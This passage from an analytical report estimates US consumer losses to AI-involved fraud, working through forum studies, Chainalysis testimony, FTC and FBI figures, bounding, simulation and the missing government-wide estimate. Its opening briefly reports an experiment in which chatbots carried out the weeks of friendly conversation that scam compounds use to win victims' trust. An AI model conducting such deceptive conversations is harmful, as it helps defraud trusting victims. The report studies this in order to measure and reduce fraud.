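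The 2.5 shouldn't go into an estimate of losses, because installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. In the compounds, workers hand a trusting victim over to senior staff who extract the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing that stage. The experiment is good evidence that software can do the weeks of friendly conversation beforehand, which occupied 87% of the staff in one operation they mapped. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so the AI would probably do better in a repeat.

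### Has AI created new offenders?

AI could also add harm by letting people commit crimes they previously couldn't, which would raise the number of offenders as well as the number of people each one targets. Criminal forums offer some evidence on whether this is happening. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, collected 97,895 forum threads posted after ChatGPT's release and read 3,203 closely. Up to the end of 2025, they found some early use of AI in large, low-profit schemes and simple click fraud. Skilled offenders used AI to check code and look things up, much as they had used search engines. Beginners got little from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts.

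Sophos' separate review, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet*, similarly found that most forum users did not rely on AI for anything complex. Sophos sells protection against cybercrime, so it had no commercial reason to play down the threat.

The University of Edinburgh's summary, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, is more reassuring than the research. It quotes a researcher saying that AI is "not delivering them real benefits". But Hughes and colleagues report that offenders widely adopted "vibe coding" (describing a program and having AI write it) from 2026, though only those who were already skilled used it well. A finding about 2025 may therefore be out of date.

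Forums also give only partial evidence, because people there mostly discuss hacking and software, and the most capable offenders deal in private. A compound worker who pastes a victim's messages into ChatGPT has no reason to tell a forum about it. The forum studies and the interviews are therefore consistent. Together they suggest that offenders commonly used AI to write messages early on, but that it took longer to matter for writing malicious code. For fraud, the forums show little sign of many new offenders up to the end of 2025, but they are the wrong place to look for changes in how established scam gangs work.

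### Do gangs that buy AI earn more?

The most quoted evidence that AI makes fraud pay better comes from the tracing company Chainalysis. Its head of cyber threat intelligence presented it to a US Senate committee in January 2026 (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). Scams whose addresses had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams with no such payments. Using 4.5 as the relative risk in the formula would make AI responsible for 78% of what the AI-linked scams took.

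The comparison can't support that, because large gangs buy more of everything. Suppose AI has no effect whatever on earnings:

| | Large gangs | Small gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 900 |
| Takings of each | $5 million | $300,000 |
| Number that buy AI tools | 40 | 36 |

The 76 buyers average $2.77 million and the 924 others average $605,000. Buyers earn 4.6 times more, although the tools did nothing.

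Burns Koven's other figures fit this explanation well. Scams that used phishing kits were "688 times more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A bundle of accounts is very unlikely to make a scammer 238 times more persuasive. These purchases are instead a sign of a big professional operation, and by the same measure a payment to an AI seller is a fairly weak sign.

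The AI-linked scams also had a median daily revenue of $4,838, against $518 for the others, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that AI-linked gangs receive many more payments rather than larger ones. Burns Koven reads the higher number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once. That may be right, and it would be the growth in targets that the simple formula misses, but a gang with nine times as many workers would produce the same numbers.

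Investigators are also more likely to spot a payment to an AI seller in a scam with thousands of known transactions than in one with ten. Some small gangs that bought the same tools will therefore be counted as not having bought them, which widens the gap between the two groups.

Chainalysis could run a better test with the data it already has. It could track each gang's takings before and after its first payment to an AI seller, and compare them with those of gangs of the same size that hadn't yet paid one. Suppose buyers go from $100,000 a month to $180,000, while the similar gangs go from $100,000 to $150,000. The purchase then accounts for $30,000 of the $180,000, or about 17%. Even that could be too high, since a gang may buy tools because it is already planning to expand. It could also be too low, because gangs in the comparison group may use AI too. Burns Koven acknowledges that many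 scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, and the blockchain wouldn't record a gang paying for ChatGPT by card.

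## Combining the evidence into a range that policy can use

An official who asks what AI-enabled fraud costs the country can't use a detector's error rate or the click rates from a phishing trial. She needs one range for one defined quantity, and an analyst has to build it from figures that different people collected for different purposes. Take the money that consumers in the United States lost in 2024 to AI-involved fraud. The calculation has only two inputs:

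AI-involved losses = all fraud losses × AI-involved share

The FTC estimated total fraud losses at between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion, depending on how often people report the largest losses. A low value for the AI share is 4.3%, the AI-labelled share of losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The high value, 50%, is an assumption.

| | AI share of 4.3% | AI share of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud: $31.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.7 billion |
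| All fraud: $195.9 billion | $8.4 billion | $98 billion |

The range runs from about $1.3 billion to $98 billion, a 73-fold spread. Uncertainty about the AI share widens it more than uncertainty about the fraud total does. Knowing the exact share would narrow the range to sixfold, while knowing the exact total would narrow it only to nearly twelvefold.

### Why 4.3% is not a floor

The FBI's AI label misses victims who never suspected AI, but it can also include complaints about fake "AI trading bots". If every AI-labelled investment complaint were about a bot with no AI in it, the share would drop to 1.3% and the bottom of the range to about $400 million.

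The 4.3% also comes from a different set of losses, because the FBI's total includes money stolen from companies, while the FTC's database mostly covers consumers. *Consumer Protection* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the FBI doesn't pass on complaints filed on behalf of a business. Leaving business email compromise out of the FBI's figures raises the share slightly, to 4.8%. The years don't match either, because the FBI had no AI label in 2024. If offenders used AI less in 2024 than in 2025, the 2025 share is too high for the 2024 losses.

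The 50% upper bound is no firmer. Investment and romance scams accounted for 46% of the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025, so someone who assumes offenders used AI in all of those scams and in no others would estimate a share near 50%. That assumption is plausible for the scam compounds, where former workers described using chatbots every day. If offenders also routinely used AI to pose as banks or tech support staff, the true share could be well above half.

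### What better evidence would remove

Since the AI share contributes most of the width, the next step should be an audit of sampled cases. The audit should measure AI's share of the money rather than its share of cases, because a small number of large frauds accounts for nearly all the losses. It can use a method from company auditing, which is to list all the dollars in order, case after case, pick 400 at random, and investigate the cases those dollars belong to. A $200,000 fraud is 100 times as likely to come up as a $2,000 one, so the percentage of picks that involve AI is an estimate of AI's share of the money. The ordinary interval for a percentage applies to this estimate, so the heavy tail is no longer a problem.

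How much this narrows the range depends on how many cases the investigators can resolve. The audit in the previous section left half its cases unclassified and put the AI share between 12% and 62%. Those shares would give a range of $3.8 billion to $121 billion, which raises the top. If more thorough investigators found AI in 96 of 400 picks, ruled it out in 264 and could not classify the other 40, the share would be between 24% and 34%, or 20% to 39% with sampling error. The range would then shrink to between $6 billion and $76 billion.

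The estimate of total fraud depends on how often people report losses of $10,000 or more. An audit can't measure that rate, but a survey could narrow its range. In 2024, 24,804 people aged 60 or over reported losing that much, not counting complaints to the FBI or from people who gave no age. If everyone reports such losses, that is also the number of victims. If only 6.7% do, as the FTC's high estimate assumes, there were about 370,000. Roughly 80 million people in the country are in this age group, so a random sample of 10,000 should include about three victims in the first case and about 46 in the second. A survey could detect that difference if interviewers checked each claim against a bank statement. Without the check, false answers from 1% of the sample would add about 100 false victims.

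Suppose the interviewers confirm 12 victims. That implies about 96,000 victims in total, with an interval of 42,000 to 150,000, and a reporting rate between 16% and 60%. Applying those rates to the FTC's largest losses gives a fraud total between $39 billion and $91 billion.

| Evidence | All fraud | AI share | AI-involved losses | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exists now | $31 billion to $196 billion | 4.3% to 50% | $1.3 billion to $98 billion | 73 |
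| With the survey | $39 billion to $91 billion | 4.3% to 50% | $1.7 billion to $46 billion | 27 |
| With the audit | $31 billion to $196 billion | 20% to 39% | $6 billion to $76 billion | 12 |
| With both | $39 billion to $91 billion | 20% to 39% | $8 billion to $35 billion | 4.5 |

The last three rows rest on invented results. They also assume that younger victims report large losses as often as older ones and that offenders used AI as often in unreported frauds as in reported ones, and either assumption could be wrong. Still, a few million dollars of fieldwork could plausibly narrow the range from 73-fold to about fivefold, which further calculation with the existing data cannot do.

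### Bounds

The range so far consists of bounds, the lowest and highest values the data allow under stated assumptions. Bounding is most useful when the analyst adds assumptions one at a time and publishes every step.

| Assumption added | Range for AI-involved losses |
|---|---|
| Offenders used AI in at least some frauds | Above zero, with no upper limit |
| The fraud total lies between the FTC's two estimates | Above zero to $196 billion |
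| The AI share is at least 4.3% | $1.3 billion to $196 billion |
| The AI share is at most 50% | $1.3 billion to $98 billion |

Each row is narrower than the one above and easier to doubt. A reader who thinks that scam gangs now use AI for nearly everything can reject the last assumption and keep the upper figure of $196 billion. The table also shows that the last step halves the top of the range based on a guess, which a single range of "$1.3 billion to $98 billion" would hide.

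### Simulation

Bounds treat the extremes as seriously as the middle. Many analysts prefer a simulation, which works like this:

1. Choose a distribution for each uncertain input, meaning a rule for how likely each value is.
2. Have a computer draw one value of each input at random and multiply them.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and report the middle one, along with the range that contains 90% of them.

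Here are the results for the same two inputs, with the same lowest and highest values, under three rules.

| Rule for drawing the inputs | Middle result | 90% of results fall between |
|---|---|---|
| Every value is equally likely | $26 billion | $6 billion and $72 billion |
| Every doubling is equally likely (5% to 10% is as likely as 20% to 40%) | $11.5 billion | $2.6 billion and $50 billion |
| Every doubling is equally likely, and a high total always comes with a high AI share | $11.5 billion | $1.7 billion and $79 billion |

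The evidence does not favour one rule over another, yet the middle result in the first row is more than double that in the second. Publishing only "a simulation of 10,000 runs gives $26 billion" would present a choice about step 1 as a finding.

The second row is much narrower than the bounds because it treats the inputs as unrelated, so two extremes rarely turn up in the same draw. But the inputs may well be related. Scam compounds take very large sums from victims who are often too ashamed to report, and compound workers use AI constantly, so if many large losses are hidden, the AI share is probably high too. The third row allows for the strongest version of that link, which restores much of the original width.

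Simulation is still worth doing when the inputs come from real samples, because the data then supply the distributions. If the inputs are guesses, it is mainly useful for finding out which guess affects the result most. I would publish the bounds as the main result and put the simulation, with at least two rules, in an appendix.

### Checks from other evidence

A second method is a check on the first only if its errors have different causes. Most of the American totals don't meet that condition. The Consumer Federation of America's July 2026 update puts all online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, which is within the FTC's range for 2024. But both estimates start from complaints, and some of the FBI's complaints are also in the FTC's database. When GAO asked how much of the agencies' 2023 complaint data concerned scams, the FBI reported $10.55 billion and the FTC $7.8 billion. GAO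 warned against adding those figures because the agencies use different methods and some of the same complaints.

The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a competing estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, with no range. It multiplies the FBI's $893 million by 7.1, the same multiplier it uses for every other crime. The result falls within the range of $1.3 billion to $98 billion above, but that range is so wide that almost any estimate would. The multiplier also does not adjust for victims who complained without mentioning AI. The press release wrongly describes AI-enabled fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion" to losses. The FBI applies its AI label to complaints it has already counted, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion total.

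Banks provide evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. They must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, which linked $200 billion of the activity reported in 2021 to impersonation, including romance and tech support scams. That is close to the FTC's high estimate of $195.9 billion, but the match is probably a coincidence and doesn't confirm the estimate. The FinCEN figure covers a different year, includes duplicate filings, and measures activity that looked suspicious rather than money that victims lost. It also predates ChatGPT, so it is no use for estimating the AI share.

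Griffin and Mei's blockchain tracing is a better check because it follows payments rather than reports. It suggests that the fraud total is nearer the bottom of the FTC's range than the top, though the tracing also misses some payments.

The last check is a ceiling, and Singer's use of New York's retail sales is still the model. The ceiling is strict for a single payment method. If a country's shops sell $15 billion of gift cards a year, scammers can't have taken $20 billion in gift cards. Income is a looser limit. A loss of $98 billion is roughly $740 for each of about 133 million American households, under 1% of a typical household's income, so income can't rule it out. Estimates for older people come closer to the limit. The FTC's upper estimate of their losses in 2025, $119.5 billion, is about $1,500 for every American over 60, or around 6% of a typical year's Social Security pension.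 That is possible, because people can lose savings as well as income, but it is high enough to justify the survey.

### How RAND tested the 60% claim

A wide range can still settle an argument. In 2010 campaigners for legalising marijuana in California said that Mexican trafficking groups earned 60% of their drug export revenue from marijuana, so legalisation would cut their income and reduce violence in Mexico. Kilmer, Caulkins, Reuter and a colleague tested the claim for RAND in *How Might Marijuana Legalization in California Affect Drug Trafficking Revenues and Violence* (2010).

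They found no public source that verified or explained the 60%. Their own preliminary estimate was 15% to 26%, in a passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Mexican Marijuana Imports to the US*. The full paper, *Reducing Drug Trafficking Revenues and Violence in Mexico*, puts the groups' gross revenue from exporting marijuana to American wholesalers at probably less than $2 billion. If $2 billion were 60% of the total, the groups would have earned about $3.3 billion from exporting all drugs, far below the $18 billion to $39 billion that official and media sources credited to Mexican and Colombian groups together.

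Kilmer and colleagues then asked the question that the campaign had skipped, which was how much of this revenue came from California. If legalisation affected only sales to Californians, they estimated, the groups would lose perhaps 2% to 4% of their drug export revenue. That implies California bought about a seventh of the exported marijuana. Even if the 60% had been right, losing a seventh of it would have cost the groups less than 9% of their revenue. (The loss could be larger if Californian growers went on to undercut Mexican marijuana in other states.)

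The top of the 15% to 26% range is nearly twice the bottom, but the researchers didn't need to narrow it because no value inside it supported the campaign's argument. Analysts of AI-enabled fraud can likewise check whether any value in their present range would change the decision before they spend money on a better estimate.

### Publishing the estimate

RAND described its method as "transparent and, hence, auditable and replicable". Most figures examined so far, including Deloitte's forecast and the eight million deepfakes, are not. The table lists what an analyst should publish, with entries for the American estimate.

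| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Money that US consumers lost in 2024 to fraud in which the offender used AI at any stage. It mostly excludes businesses. |
| Data | The FTC's reported losses by size and its reporting rates; the FBI's AI-labelled losses for 2025 |
| Code | A spreadsheet or program that anyone can run with other inputs |
| Range | $1.3 billion to $98 billion, with no best single figure |
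| Weakest assumptions | An AI share of at most 50%; the reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more |
| Revisions | A new estimate when the FBI publishes its next AI figures, with 2024 recalculated by the same method |
| Funder | Who paid, and whether they sell anything that a larger figure would help them sell |

The range has to come before any headline figure, because readers will remember only one number, usually the largest. The FTC gave Congress both ends of its range in its report on older consumers. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, it said that losses for 2024 "could be as high as $195.9 billion". By September 2026 an Associated Press story in Fortune was reporting that the FTC "estimates that real losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion", or $550 million a day. The story doesn't mention the low estimate, which works out at $86 million a day. A title such as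 "Between $31 billion and $196 billion" is clumsy, but much harder to misquote.

When the method changes, the analyst should recalculate at least one earlier year with the new method, so that readers can tell how much of any change in the estimate comes from the method rather than from the amount of crime.

### Does anyone need the number?

This work may be pointless if officials ignore the result. Reuter (1996), in *The Mismeasurement of Illegal Drug Markets*, argued that this had happened in drug policy. Official estimates of drug production and prices were so erratic that even the direction of a yearly change could be wrong, yet he argued that this caused no trouble, because officials had chosen their policies for other reasons and used the numbers only as decoration. He thought it reflected badly on drug policy that policymakers could do without decent figures. If he was right, better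 estimates won't displace mythical numbers, because nobody faces consequences for using a bad one.

The FBI has recently made a more practical case against estimating. GAO had recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates financial products, produce a single government-wide estimate of scam losses that allows for unreported cases. According to *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, the FBI answered that diverting law enforcement staff to this work would not be a wise use of taxpayers' money, and that agencies with a statistical or consumer protection role were better placed to do it. GAO replied that it had asked the agencies to collaborate, and that estimates help to set priorities and work out the return on anti-fraud spending.

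Both sides have a point, because a committee dividing a budget needs a national total, while an agent tracing a stolen wire transfer doesn't.

| Decision | Figure needed |
|---|---|
| Divide a budget between fraud and other crimes | A total, accurate to within a factor of two or three |
| Make banks refund scam victims | Total losses by bank transfer, and how they are spread across cases; no AI share |
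| Judge whether a bank's new warning screen works | Losses per 1,000 customers, with and without the screen |
| Judge whether a national strategy works | A trend from a survey that doesn't change |
| Restrict voice-cloning software | AI-added harm from cloned voices |
| Tell people what a scam usually costs | The median loss |

The FTC already publishes some of these figures. Its median reported loss in 2024 was $900 for people aged 60 and over, and $1,650 for those over 80. Trends are harder to interpret. Bagdoyan cites Australia, where reported scam losses fell by 13.1% from 2022 to 2023 and the government credited its National Anti-Scam Centre. Over the same period, losses reported to the FBI rose by about 21%, from $10.3 billion to $12.5 billion. The contrast is encouraging for the Australian approach, but a change in reporting could explain some of the gap.

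When a decision does need a total, the analyst can turn the question round and calculate the loss at which a policy would pay for itself:

break-even loss = yearly cost of the policy ÷ share of losses it would prevent

Suppose a rule requiring voice-cloning companies to check the speaker's consent would cost them $100 million a year and prevent 5% of AI-involved fraud losses, after allowing for offenders who switch to human callers. The rule would pay for itself if those losses exceed $2 billion. Nearly all of the $1.3 billion to $98 billion range is above that, so the government could go ahead without a better estimate. If the rule cost $2 billion, the break-even loss would be $40 billion, which is near the middle of the range, and it would make sense to pay for the audit and the survey first. The 5% is as uncertain as the total, so a trial of the rule might be more useful than either study.

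Reuter's argument probably holds best for figures that no rule depends on, and less well where a liability rule applies. ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore can hold technology, telecoms or financial companies liable when they do too little to protect customers, while the United States has not gone that far. Once companies have to pay, they have a reason to challenge figures that are too high, and victims' groups to challenge those that are too low. Neither drug agencies nor their critics had that incentive with heroin figures.

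### The missing American estimate

In April 2025 GAO reported that the US government had no estimate of all the money lost to scams, no common definition of a scam and no national strategy against them. None of the 13 agencies it spoke to knew of a government-wide strategy. GAO made 16 recommendations, and the FBI disagreed with three, including those to produce a single estimate and adopt a common definition.

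Agencies disagree about how to define a scam. In 2023 the Federal Reserve defined it as the use of deception or manipulation for financial gain. The FTC objected that it has used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades and that the Federal Reserve's wording doesn't fit the FTC's legal duties. Asking victims to classify their own cases doesn't solve this problem. The FBI's complaint form once let people choose the type of crime, but they mostly chose wrongly, so FBI analysts now decide from the written account. A tick-box for AI would probably be even less reliable, because victims can more easily tell what a scammer asked for than what software the scammer used.

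More than a year later, in July 2026, the recommendations for a strategy, a single estimate and a common definition were all still open, according to GAO. The FBI had paused work on the strategy to respond to a March presidential order on cybercrime, and was waiting for Congress to pass scam legislation before settling a definition. The CFPB wanted to see what the FBI and the FTC did first. The FTC pointed to its own estimate of $158.3 billion for 2023, which is the upper end of its range for that year and covers all consumer fraud.

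The government also struggles to add up money it handles itself. Democrats on the Joint Economic Committee reported in October 2026 that there was no unified account of what agencies had seized from scam compounds or returned to victims. ABC News puts the FTC's refunds to fraud victims in fiscal 2025 at $1.83 billion, while the FTC's report on older consumers gives $311 million returned to consumers. The larger figure may include refunds that companies paid directly under FTC orders, but neither source explains the difference. Any range for hidden losses will be wide when two official figures for refunds can differ sixfold.

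In November 2026 Senator Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, introduced a bill to create a National Office for Scam and Fraud Prevention in the White House. *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* (Schoeff, 2026) reports that the office would write a "lexicon of fraud" so that federal law enforcement agencies use the same terms. It was unclear whether the Senate would act before the end of the year, but an aide said the bill would remain a priority in the next Congress. The lexicon would be a good place to separate AI-involved fraud from AI-dependent fraud, which no federal definition yet does.

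The Democrats' report also urged Congress to pass pending legislation that would give victims one place to report losses. That would help victims but would probably make reported losses jump, as complaints did when the FTC shortened its form. Unless the old systems keep running alongside the new one for a year, nobody will be able to tell whether the reform reduced fraud.
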